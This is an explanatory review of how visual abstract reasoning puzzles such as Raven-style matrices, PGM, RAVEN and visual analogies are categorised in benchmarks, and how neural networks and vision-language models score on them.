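# Taxonomies of visual abstract reasoning puzzles for vision-language models

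## What visual abstract reasoning puzzles are and why they are sorted into categories

Visual abstract reasoning puzzles are picture puzzles in which a hidden rule relates the pictures to one another. The solver must find and apply the rule, usually by picking the picture that continues a row or fills a gap. Raven's Progressive Matrices, 3-by-3 grids with one cell missing, are the best-known kind. Researchers use the puzzles to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They group the puzzles into benchmarks (fixed collections with a scoring method), divide each benchmark into categories such as logical operation, 3D geometry or movement, and report a score for each category.

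*A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) distinguishes these puzzles from several similar tasks. Visual question answering pairs every image with its own question in words, while commonsense and physical reasoning tasks draw on knowledge of everyday scenes or mechanics. An abstract puzzle requires little or no such knowledge, and its makers even assume that the solver has never seen the shapes before.

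The puzzles come from human intelligence testing, which began using nonverbal material early. In the First World War, the US Army gave a nonverbal test, Army Beta, to recruits who could not read or did not speak English (Sinharay and Feinberg, 2024, *Subscores*). In *MM-IQ*, Cai, Yang and Hu (2025) apply the same reasoning to models, since a puzzle that needs little language or knowledge makes it easier to see whether a model can reason.

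### The parts of an item

A visual abstract reasoning puzzle might show a row of four frames. A small black square is in the top left corner of the first frame, the top right of the second and the bottom right of the third. The fourth frame is empty. Below the row are four options, each with the square in a different corner. The answer is bottom left, because the square moves one corner clockwise from frame to frame.

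An item is the whole puzzle with its answer options, a panel is one of its small pictures, and the rule is the regularity that makes one answer correct. *MARVEL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition in which an item has context panels $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a blank panel $p_b$, four choices and a pattern $P$ that governs the panels. The correct choice preserves $P$ when it fills the blank. In the black square example, if the corners are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise from the top left, panel $k$ shows the square in corner $(k-1) \bmod 4$. The fourth panel therefore shows it in corner 3, the bottom left.

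The three wrong options are called distractors, though Małkiński and Mańdziuk use that word for irrelevant shapes inside a panel. Each distractor here matches a particular mistake. A solver who picks bottom right has left the square where it was, one who picks top right has moved it backwards, and one who picks top left has moved it two corners. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) builds its distractors the same way, for instance by including a mirror image to catch a solver who confuses reflection with rotation. A wrong answer therefore gives some information about how the solver went wrong.

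A right answer can also be misleading, because the solver may have reached it by a shortcut, a method that does not use the intended rule. For example, someone could see that three of the four corners have been used and pick the remaining one without noticing that the square moves clockwise. Adding a panel would prevent this shortcut. If the row shows the square in all four corners and the fifth frame is blank, the clockwise rule still gives an answer (top left), but there is no unused corner left to pick.

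Two reference points help in interpreting a score: the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and about 17% with six. Sinha and colleagues use four options in some tasks and six in others, so a score of 30% would be five points above chance in a four-option task and thirteen above it in a six-option task. The human baseline is the score of a sample of people on the same items, and it depends a good deal on who is in the sample. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of 30 people aged 10 to 50. Song, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPuzzles*, recruited 70 college-level volunteers and reported percentiles, which show the spread among people as well as the typical score. A model's distance from "human level" may therefore differ between two benchmarks partly because different people took the tests.

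### Four axes for sorting the same item

The black-square item can be sensibly labeled in at least four ways. It is a sequence by format, meaning how the panels are arranged and what the solver has to do with them. It is a movement item by rule. Its content is geometric shapes, rather than irregular outlines or photographs of real things. The mental operation is induction, because the solver infers a general rule from a few instances.

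Each label can change while the others stay roughly the same. If the clockwise square is put into a 3-by-3 grid, with every row starting in a different corner, the format becomes a matrix but the rule is still movement. If the format stays a row but the square holds still and each panel has one more dot than the last, the rule becomes counting. Replacing the square with a photograph of a cat changes only the content. Printing the rule above the row changes the mental operation from induction to deduction, because the solver only needs to work out what follows from a known rule.

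The fourth axis, mental operation, is less reliable than the other three because it is a guess about the solver, whereas anyone who knows the solution can check an item's format, rule and content against the page. One person may rotate the picture mentally while another recites "top left, top right, bottom right" and continues the list, and a vision-language model may well do something closer to the second. A category name taken from this axis therefore describes the method the puzzle's makers had in mind.

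Małkiński and Mańdziuk avoid choosing a single axis. They place every puzzle type on five dimensions at once:

- the shapes in the panels;
- the hidden rules;
- the target task (selecting an answer, generating one or describing it in words);
- the cognitive function, which is either completing a pattern or discriminating between panels;
- the specific challenge, such as extrapolating to values outside the range seen before.

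Jiang and colleagues likewise treat pattern, input shape and panel arrangement as separate dimensions. But a benchmark's headline results usually use one category per item, so someone has to choose which category each item belongs to.

Benchmarks sort puzzles by different features. Jiang and colleagues would classify the black-square item by its rule, as "temporal movement". Song and colleagues, who sort mostly by type of inference, would classify it as "inductive reasoning". *VisuLogic* (2025) has categories for the visible property at issue, such as quantity, position and style, and the item would presumably go under position. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) has a category for sequence completion, which is a format. A model that solved this item would therefore get credit for a different ability in each benchmark.

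Many schemes also mix axes within one list, which causes more trouble than the choice of axis. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues list three formats (matrix, sequence and odd-one-out) beside two spatial operations (figure rotation and 3D visualization), so a row of figures that each turn by 90 degrees fits two of the five categories. Cai and colleagues have one category for movement, which is a rule, and another for concrete objects, which are content, so a vase that rotates from panel to panel fits both. The ten categories in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) include tasks, such as board games and geolocation, alongside inductive and deductive reasoning, although working out the result of a board position would normally take deduction. Sinha and colleagues use only mental operations (abstraction, relation and transformation), but the black square is still ambiguous, because finding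 its rule is abstraction and carrying out the quarter turn is transformation. Annotators can settle such cases by convention, but the meaning of the scores then depends partly on that convention.

### What a category score is for

In educational testing, a subscore is a score on part of a test, such as the algebra score within a mathematics exam. Sinharay and Feinberg say that a useful subscore must be reliable enough for its purpose and provide information that the total score does not. They compare subscores to a census, where a national total is easy to estimate well, but figures for every small district take an enormous amount of data and are worth collecting only if somebody needs them.

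Benchmark authors use categories mainly to locate a model's weaknesses. If a model handles counting but fails on solids seen from another side, its developers know which skill to investigate. Small categories make such weaknesses hard to identify reliably. If a category holds 45 items and a model gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, and halving it would take four times as many items. A ten-point gap between two categories of that size is therefore weak evidence that the model is worse at one than the other.

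Category scores also help compare models, because two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. One may score about equally in every category, while the other scores high on matrix puzzles and near chance on 3D ones. This difference matters to someone choosing a model for a spatial task.

A third use of categories is to support a claim of coverage. Cai and colleagues call their benchmark comprehensive because it has eight categories, while earlier benchmarks have an average of three. But such counts depend on how researchers divide the puzzles. Jiang and colleagues count six patterns in their own benchmark, listing quantities and mathematical operations separately. Cai and colleagues merge those two and count five patterns for the same puzzles.

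### Two ways to average the categories

Whoever wants a single overall figure has to decide how much each category counts. Let category $k$ hold $n_k$ items, let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy on it, and let there be $K$ categories. The item-weighted mean is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k},$$

which is simply the share of all items that the model answers correctly. The unweighted category mean is

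$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k,$$

in which a category of ten items counts as much as one of a thousand. Imagine a benchmark with 90 movement items and 10 items on 3D shapes, and a model that solves 80% of the former and 20% of the latter. Its item-weighted mean is 74% and its unweighted category mean is 50%.

The unweighted and item-weighted means are equal when all categories are the same size, or when size and accuracy are uncorrelated across categories. Song and colleagues kept their five categories between 200 and 286 items, so the two means differ little there. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report the unweighted mean, and their categories of abstract puzzles range from 106 items (odd-one-out) to 210 (3D visualization). Each of these two categories counts for 20% of their mean, whereas in an item-weighted mean they would count for about 13% and 27%.

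Neither mean is correct in general. The item-weighted mean depends on the mix of puzzles the benchmark happens to contain. The unweighted mean removes that dependence, but it assumes that categories are the right units to weight equally, and it gives the noisy score of a tiny category as much weight as any other.

### Construct and validity

Each test is meant to measure a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly. For a whole benchmark the construct is abstract visual reasoning, and for a single category it is something narrower, such as reasoning about movement. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint handbook from three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a given use, not of the test itself. The same results might well justify saying that one model solves more exam-style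 picture sequences than another, but not that it is better at abstract reasoning.

Content validity concerns whether the items cover the important parts of the construct. A test made of five hundred items in which squares move clockwise would measure that one rule precisely but omit counting, symmetry and logic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and recommends measuring the components of an ability separately and sampling items that represent the whole range of the task. It found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Puzzle collections drawn from public exams may also be unrepresentative, because the frequency of each rule reflects examiners' habits.

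Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same thing. If two benchmarks each have a movement category, models that rank high in one should rank high in the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things can give different results. If movement items and counting items always rank models in the same order, the two category names may describe one ability, or the general quality of the model.

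Evidence from AI benchmarks in general is not encouraging about whether this happens in practice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Capability benchmarks that shared a label such as "reasoning" or "knowledge" often agreed no more closely than those with different labels. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. They also point out that a low correlation can be interpreted in more than one way, because two reasoning benchmarks may rest on different but equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

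The design effect suggests a fairly direct check for puzzle categories, which goes back to the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959. A researcher writes movement items and counting items, each as both sequences and matrices, and scores the four groups separately. If scores on movement sequences correlate more strongly with scores on movement matrices than with scores on counting sequences, the rule is a meaningful way to sort puzzles. If the reverse is true, format matters more. The check only works with models that do better than guessing. When every model scores near 25%, the differences between category scores are mostly luck, and the correlations between them can't be used to judge either kind of validity.

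## Raven-style matrices: sorting puzzles by their rules

A Raven-style matrix is a grid of panels with the bottom-right panel missing. The solver usually picks from eight options, so chance accuracy is 12.5%. The British psychologist John Raven designed the first test of this kind in the 1930s for a study of the causes of intellectual disability. Yang and Kunda (2023) explain in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that the study had to reach whole families at home, at school and at work. Some people could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so Raven needed items understandable without words. In the practice items, the examiner shows which option is right but never explains why, because the test measures the ability to find the rule.

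### Solving a matrix step by step

The matrix below follows three rules at once.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 white circle | 2 white triangles | 3 white squares |
| Middle row | 1 grey triangle | 2 grey squares | 3 grey circles |
| Bottom row | 1 black square | 2 black circles | ? |

In both complete rows, the number of shapes goes from one to two to three, so the missing panel needs three shapes. Shading stays the same within a row, so they must be black. Finding the kind of shape requires comparing rows. Each complete row has one panel each of circles, triangles and squares, in a different order. The bottom row already has squares and circles, so the answer is three black triangles. Someone who overlooked the shape rule might pick three black circles instead.

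Reading down the columns gives the same answer but different rules. The number of shapes now stays constant, and the shading changes step by step from white to black. The name of a rule therefore depends partly on the reading direction, so anyone classifying the puzzles has to choose one. Most later work uses a classification that describes rows.

### The five rules in Raven's test

That classification dates from 1990 and comes from the psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell, in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*. They analyzed Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult version of the test for able adults, and found five classes of rule:

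- **Constant in a row:** an attribute keeps one value along a row but may change between rows, like the shading above.
- **Quantitative pairwise progression:** an attribute grows or shrinks by a step from one panel to the next, like the number of shapes above.
- **Figure addition or subtraction:** the third panel joins the figures of the first two, or takes one away from the other. A vertical line and a horizontal line make a cross.
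- **Distribution of three values:** three values each appear once in every row, like circle, triangle and square above.
- **Distribution of two values:** an element appears in two panels of a row and is absent from the third.

An item can combine several rules. Carpenter, Just and Shell concluded that some people solve more items than others mainly because they are better at finding abstract relations and at keeping track of many subgoals. Keeping track of subgoals has more to do with the number of rules in an item than with their type. Psychologists still disagree about how much the type of rule affects difficulty. Yang and Kunda cite several studies of people in which it mattered a good deal, as well as researchers who put more weight on the number of rules and elements.

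A list of rules can also be used to create puzzles. In 1986 the psychologists Lutz Hornke and Michael Habon hired university students to make matrices by a fixed procedure. For each item, a student chose one or two rules, each rule's direction, and a way of combining the rules in one figure. The students produced 648 items. When people took the test, those choices explained about 40% of the differences in difficulty between items, so an item's rule is a fairly weak guide to how hard people will find it.

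### PGM: a grammar of relations, objects and attributes

Neural networks need far more items than students can draw. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program that generated 1.2 million matrices for training and 200,000 for testing. They called the collection Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. Each item starts from a structure $S$, a set of one to four triples $[r, o, a]$:

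- the relation $r$ is progression, XOR, OR, AND or consistent union;
- the object $o$ is a shape or a line;
- the attribute $a$ is size, type, color, position or number.

This gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 possible triples, of which PGM uses 29. Many of the others make no sense, such as a progression on the type of line, since line types have no natural order.

Most of PGM's relations correspond to rules in Carpenter's list. Consistent union is distribution of three values, and OR, which puts everything from the first two panels into the third, is a form of figure addition. XOR ("exclusive or") keeps what appears in exactly one of the first two panels. If both panels have a dot, the third has none, and if only one has it, the third has it too, so the dot appears in two of the three panels. This is distribution of two values. AND keeps what the first two panels share. PGM has no constancy relation,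 but an attribute that no triple covers may stay the same throughout the matrix.

Suppose the program draws this structure:

$$S = \{[\text{progression}, \text{shape}, \text{number}],\ [\text{XOR}, \text{line}, \text{type}]\}$$

The program then chooses values that obey both triples. In the bottom row, it might put four shapes in the first panel and five in the second, so the third needs six. The first panel also has a horizontal and a vertical line, and the second has a vertical and a diagonal one. XOR removes the vertical line, because both panels have it, and keeps the other two. The right answer is six shapes with a horizontal and a diagonal line. If another option had six shapes and all three lines, a solver who applied OR would choose it. Finally, the program sets the remaining attributes, such as the color of the shapes, either to one fixed value or to random values that make the rule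 harder to spot.

### What the held-out splits tested

Because each item comes with its list of triples, Barrett and colleagues could reserve certain triples for the test items. They did this in several ways and compared the results with a neutral split, in which training and test items use the same triples. The scores below are for their best network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN). Chance is 12.5%. "Familiar items" are new puzzles of the kind the network trained on.

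| Split | What is new in the test items | Familiar items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | Colors or sizes between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two attributes that never had rules in the same item | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Two triples that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
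| Held-out triples | Triples that never occurred at all | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Held-out line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape color | Any rule about the color of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | Colors or sizes beyond the training range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

These results are dated. They describe a network trained on over a million matrices, whereas researchers usually give current vision-language models the puzzles without special training. But they are still relevant to what a rule category measures, because XOR was not a single skill for this network. It was trained on rules applied to the color of lines, yet it performed at chance when the rules applied to the color of shapes. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply XOR to the color of lines could almost certainly apply it to the color of shapes.

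Scores on ordinary items show the same pattern. Among items with a single triple, WReN solved 64.7% of those with OR and 53.2% of those with XOR. The gap between attributes was much larger, with WReN solving 80.1% of items about the number of shapes and 26.4% of items about their size. Sorting the items only by relation would have hidden this gap. It would also have mixed failures of perception with failures of reasoning, since the network may have had trouble seeing small differences in size.

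### RAVEN and the flaw in its answer options

RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has fewer relations than PGM but more ways of arranging shapes within a panel. *Multi-Granularity Modularized Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists its four rules as constant, progression, arithmetic and distribute three. Arithmetic makes the third panel the sum or difference of the first two. RAVEN's seven layouts are a single centered shape, a 2-by-2 grid, a 3-by-3 grid, two shapes side by side, two shapes one above the other, a shape inside another, and a small grid inside a shape.

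Each part of a layout can follow its own rules. In a matrix with a grid inside a shape, the outer shape might follow the distribute-three rule while the number of dots inside follows the arithmetic rule. Suppose the first two rows each use a circle, a square and a triangle, and the last row begins with a circle around one dot and a square around two dots. The answer is then a triangle around three dots.

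Researchers usually report RAVEN scores by layout, even though the items are generated from rules. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, a trained version of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 solved about 98% of the items with two shapes side by side but only 67% of those with a 2-by-2 grid. These scores, too, are out of date, and they are also flawed because a solver could find the correct answer from RAVEN's answer options alone.

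Barrett and colleagues had checked PGM for this kind of shortcut by training a network on the eight options alone, without the matrix. It scored 22.4%, ten points above chance, so the options contained a little information about the answer. In RAVEN, the options alone were nearly enough to identify the answer, because the program that generated them made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. If the answer is a medium grey triangle, the wrong options might include a medium grey square, a large grey triangle and a medium black triangle. Most options are then medium, most are grey and most are triangles, so a solver can find the answer by picking the only option with the most common size, colour and shape.

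The I-RAVEN paper reports that a network trained on RAVEN's answer options alone picked the right answer more than 90% of the time. I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN, generates the options differently. The program starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one attribute changed, such as grey to black. It then copies both options with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. If the other two attributes are shape and size, the eight options could be every combination of triangle or square, medium or large, and grey or black. Each value appears in exactly half of the options, so choosing the most common values no longer reveals the answer. On these options, the network that never saw the matrix scored close to chance.

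Some networks that did see the matrix also did worse after the repair. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of CoPINet, which solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN. The flaw may also explain why WReN, the best network on PGM, scored only 14.7% on RAVEN in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. WReN scores each option separately, so it can't easily find the attribute values that are most common among the options.

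### What matrices measure in people

Raven based his test on the work of Charles Spearman, who had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general factor he called *g*. He also distinguished between the ability to make sense of something confusing and the ability to recall what one has learned. Raven designed the matrices to measure the first ability and a separate vocabulary test to measure the second. Yang and Kunda consider the matrices a well-validated test of general intelligence, mainly because scores on them correlate highly with scores on all the other common intelligence tests.

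Whether the matrices measure one ability or several matters when sorting them by rule. Psychologists study this question with factor analysis, using it to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why people who solve some items also tend to solve certain others. If each rule needed its own ability, people who solved one progression item would tend to solve the others, regardless of how they did on addition items.

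Early evidence seemed to support this. In 1981 Ronna Dillon and colleagues reported two factors in the Advanced Progressive Matrices, one for adding and subtracting figures and one for progressions. But later studies mostly failed to find the same split. In 1998 Douglas Bors and Tonya Stokes tested about 500 university students and found that a single factor described the results well enough. In 2004 Richard Lynn and colleagues did find three factors in Raven's Standard test, using data from about 2,700 Estonian adolescents. They interpreted the factors as completing a visual pattern, verbal-analytic reasoning and visuospatial ability, with a general factor above all three. None of these matches a rule in Carpenter's list. Items of similar difficulty also tend to group into factors, even when all the items require the same ability. Overall, the evidence that different rules need different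 abilities in people is weak.

Even if the items measure mostly one thing, it may not be general intelligence (*g*). The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued in 2015 that Raven's test is not a pure measure of *g*. In three large samples, *g* accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and a narrower factor for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) accounted for about a tenth. Another quarter was reliable but specific to the test, so it reflected something like skill at matrices.

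Defenders of the test have some good replies. Any test with only one format will partly measure skill at that format, and half is still a large share for one short test. The estimates also depend on which other tests the researcher includes, because *g* is whatever those tests have in common. Raven paired the matrices with a vocabulary test, so he did not expect them to cover everything. These replies support using the matrices as one test among several, but not treating a matrix score as a measure of intelligence in general, and they do not explain the quarter that is specific to matrices.

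Practice is a further problem when testing neural networks. Barrett and colleagues note that heavy preparation can invalidate the test even for people, who learn tricks that work only on matrices. Yang and Kunda call it a "big misuse" to treat the matrices as plain problem-solving exercises and then make grand claims about an AI system's abilities.

### How vision-language models score on matrices

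In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten vision-language models 140 RAVEN matrices as part of a benchmark called NeuroCognition. The 140 items, 20 from each layout, were shown as images, without examples. Averaged over the layouts, Qwen3-VL-235B did best with 49.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (40.0%), GLM 4.6V (35.7%) and GPT-5 (27.9%). The other six scored between 10% and 22%, and three of them did no better than guessing (about 13%). Haznitrama and colleagues cite a human average of 81.4%. All ten models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

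The items came from the original RAVEN, where voting on the options' attributes reveals the answer, but no model came near the score this method would produce. The trained networks had learned the method from thousands of items with answers, while these models attempted each puzzle without solved examples.

The vision-language models struggled with different layouts than the trained network did. ResNet-50 did nearly its best on two shapes side by side and did worst on grids. The ten vision-language models averaged 17% on two shapes side by side and about 30% on each kind of grid. With only 20 items per layout, some of this difference may be due to the particular items. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a layout is easy or hard in itself.

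Haznitrama and colleagues also tested models on 200 text matrices made of character strings. The puzzles were new, rather than RAVEN items put into words, and used rules such as "the number of vowels is even" or "the characters are in ascending order". Most models did much better on these than on images. With eight options, Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0% on text and 10.0% on images, and GPT-5 scored 54.0% on text. Nine people who tried a sample of the text items averaged 43.0%, far below the human average on images. Because people did worse on text and most models did better, Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with images lies in the models and not in the task. The direction of the effect supports them, but its size is hard to interpret because the text puzzles also have different rules.

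A fairer comparison would keep the rules and change only how the puzzle is presented. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor Webb and colleagues that comes closer to this. Webb's team replaced each picture with digits for attributes such as type, size and color, keeping the relations between panels intact. Language models then did about as well as people. This suggests that much of the trouble with picture matrices comes from reading the pictures. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues test this more directly in VRIQ, a benchmark that also has a matrix category. Shah and colleagues caution that a model that matches people's scores may still reach its answers in a different way.

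The answer format also affects scores. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the options from the text puzzles and asked for the missing string, GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5% while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 22. Hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference on average, in text or in images, so the models apparently did not lack knowledge of the possible rules.

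In people, matrix scores correlate highly with scores on other intelligence tests. Across these ten models, scores on picture matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 general benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they give little reason to treat a model's matrix score as a measure of its general ability, as psychologists often do with people.

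*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Canada and Germany. The matrices had four options, so chance was 25%. The children also took tests of vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, mental rotation and understanding other people's beliefs. Larger models generally did better on every task except mental rotation, where all models were near chance. The models did fairly well on language and mathematics, but even the best, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, struggled with matrices.

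Tan and colleagues also looked at which mistakes the models made. They ran each model at least ten times on every item, with the options in a different order each time, and compared how often the model chose each option with how often children of a given ability chose it. In mathematics, small models made mistakes like those of less able children, and large models made mistakes like those of more able children. But on matrices, most models' answers were about equally far from those of children at every ability level, so a low matrix score does not mean that a model reasons like a young child.

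The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on small models. In a preliminary test, InternVL 8B went from 44.3% to 57.0% on matrices when the prompt had a clearer layout and told the model it was an expert. The expert instruction lowered the score of the smaller InternVL 2B, which got 38.0% with the basic prompt and 17.7%, well below chance, with its worst one.

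## Visual analogy, extrapolation, odd-one-out and grouping: sorting puzzles by format and challenge

Puzzles can also present rules in formats other than a matrix. The solver may have to apply a rule from one pair of pictures to another, find the one picture that breaks a rule, or identify the rule that separates two groups of pictures. Małkiński and Mańdziuk created their five dimensions to describe all these formats, so that researchers could see what a benchmark requires before choosing it.

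### One item on five dimensions

An item might have two rows of three panels. In the top row, the first panel has circles in the top left and top right corners, the second has circles in the top right and bottom left, and the third has circles in all three places. In the bottom row, the first panel has a square and a star, the second has a star and a triangle, and the third is blank. The positions in the top row follow the rule OR, which PGM also uses. Applying OR to the kinds of shape in the bottom row puts a square, a star and a triangle in the blank panel.

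| Dimension | Possible values | This item |
|---|---|---|
| Input shapes | Geometric (from a small fixed set) or abstract (irregular outlines that rarely recur) | Geometric |
| Hidden rules | Explicit (from a fixed list, such as OR or progression) or abstract (an open-ended range of ideas) | Explicit |
| Target task | Classification (choose an option), generation (produce the missing picture) or description (put the rule into words) | Classification, if there are options |
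| Cognitive function | Completion (fill a gap) or discrimination (tell panels apart) | Both |
| Specific challenge | Domain transfer, extrapolation or arithmetic | Domain transfer, because the rule moves from positions to kinds of shape |

The item counts as both completion and discrimination because filling the gap also requires comparing the options. Małkiński and Mańdziuk apply the same reasoning to nearly every puzzle, so this dimension separates few benchmarks. The target task is more informative, since most benchmarks use classification, but the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows the solver a few pairs of colored input and output grids and requires them to draw the output for a new input grid.

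Arithmetic puzzles have numbers inside the shapes. For example, the first panel might have 30 and 2, the second 45 and 3, and the third 15 and a blank. The missing number is 1, because the left number divided by the right is always 15. On one set of such puzzles, people solved 78% and the best neural network of the time solved 25%.

### Visual analogies and their wrong options

A visual analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to D", with D missing. If A is a small circle, B a large circle and C a small star, then D is a large star. The two-row item above is a longer version that follows the design in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019). That design uses four relations (XOR, OR, AND and progression) and seven attributes, such as shape size or line color. The hardest items apply the same relation to one attribute in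 the top row and a different attribute in the bottom row.

Whether such an item requires an analogy depends on its distractors. If the wrong options contain random shapes, such as a hexagon and a circle, they look right because the bottom row is about kinds of shape, but they don't complete it by any rule. A solver can then ignore the top row and pick the only option that makes the bottom row follow a rule. If the wrong options are instead a star alone (AND) or a square and a triangle (XOR), each completes the bottom row by a rule, and the solver needs the top row to tell which rule applies. Hill and colleagues call the first kind of distractor perceptually plausible and the second semantically plausible.

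To check for the shortcut, they trained a network that never saw the top row. It reached 97% with random distractors and 32% with rule-following distractors, not far above the chance level of 25%. The choice of distractors also affected what networks learned. On items that paired two attributes in a new way, a network trained with rule-following distractors scored 83%, while one trained with random distractors scored 58%. An "analogy" category in a benchmark can therefore mostly measure the ability to complete a single row.

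### How vision-language models do on analogies

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested analogies simple enough for three-year-olds. Each item shows a toy or household object before and after a change in color, size, number, rotation or reflection. If a toy doubles in size, the solver first says what changed (its size), then how (it got bigger), and finally picks the matching change to a different object from three options. The rule always stays within one attribute, unlike in the hardest items of Hill and colleagues, so the solver never has to turn a change in size into a change in color.

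The study tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Adults were nearly perfect at every step, and the children scored well above chance. The models did best at naming what had changed, worse at specifying how, and worst at applying the change to a new object. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, since it gets 25% on the first question and 33% on the other two. On number and reflection, o1 did worse than the children. It came close to adults only on color in a harder version, which had more kinds of change and different starting values for the two objects. The children gave only 84 answers per kind of change, two each, so small differences between them and the models are weak evidence.

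Some of the models' failures were in perceiving the change, before any reasoning about rules. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, two open models, reported a change in every item where nothing had changed. The models also often failed to apply the correct rule to number, rotation or reflection, even when Yiu and colleagues told them what it was.

KiVA limits the solver to a set of options. *VOILA* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the solver to describe or draw the fourth picture. Its AI-generated pictures vary in the number of subjects, the kind of subject and the action. If the first three show two dogs walking, four bears walking and one dog reading, the answer is three bears reading. The number goes up by two, dogs become bears, and the action stays the same within each pair.

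A second set of items adds a distraction, a property that follows no pattern and that the solver should ignore. If the three actions are walking, swimming and reading, for example, any action is acceptable in the fourth picture. People recruited online described the right picture about 70% of the time in both sets. GPT-4o scored 29% without distraction and 6% with it. Llama 3.2 did better with distraction (13%) than without (7%), so which set is harder depends on the model.

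Yilmaz and colleagues also scored the steps before the answer. On items with distraction, GPT-4o described 79% of the pictures correctly and identified 43% of the relations. Given correct descriptions of the pictures, it identified 97% of the relations, which suggests that it mainly struggled to extract the right details from the pictures. But given the correct relations, it still completed only 17% of the analogies. On items without distraction, replacing the pictures with text raised its score from 22% to 49% when it answered directly, well below people's score with pictures. GPT-4o also did the grading, but its error rate of up to 10% per step is too small to explain these gaps.

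Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between model and human scores is a poor guide to current models. The differences between steps are more useful, because a single analogy score would combine errors in seeing the pictures, finding the relation and applying it.

### Two meanings of extrapolation

In everyday language, extrapolation often means continuing a series, such as following one, two and three dots with four. In machine learning, it usually means applying a rule to values outside the range of the training data. For a network trained only on rows with up to five dots, continuing six, seven, eight with nine is extrapolation in both senses, while continuing one, two, three with four is extrapolation only in the everyday sense. Yiu and colleagues use "visual extrapolation" to mean applying a change to a new object, which may involve neither.

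When Małkiński and Mańdziuk list extrapolation as a challenge, they mean going beyond the training range. However, they also list "visual extrapolation problems" as a type of puzzle, alongside matrices and odd-one-out, and later benchmarks such as MM-IQ include extrapolation among their formats. Treating extrapolation as a format is a mistake, because the same puzzle can require it from one network but not from another, depending on their training data.

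Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, measured how performance falls as test values move further from the training range. Their analogies consist of green squares that vary in size, brightness and position, with 42 levels of each. They trained networks on levels 1 to 7 and tested them on levels 8 to 14, 15 to 21, and so on up to 36 to 42. PGM's extrapolation split, by contrast, tests only the range next to the training values. There were seven answer options, so chance was about 14%. An ordinary network scored 94.8% within its training range, 23.9% in the next range and 16.7% in the furthest.

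Webb and colleagues improved this by rescaling what the network passes on about each picture. If $z_t$ is the value of one internal feature for picture $t$, the network replaces it with

$$z'_t = \gamma\,\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the four pictures of the analogy, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Suppose a feature simply tracked size, and the four squares had sizes 1, 3, 4 and 6. Their distances from the mean are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Sizes 36, 38, 39 and 41 have exactly the same distances, so the rest of the network sees a familiar problem. With this change, accuracy was 99.1% in the training range, 77.0% in the next and 61.6% in the furthest. The features are learned and don't track size perfectly, which may be why the score still fell.

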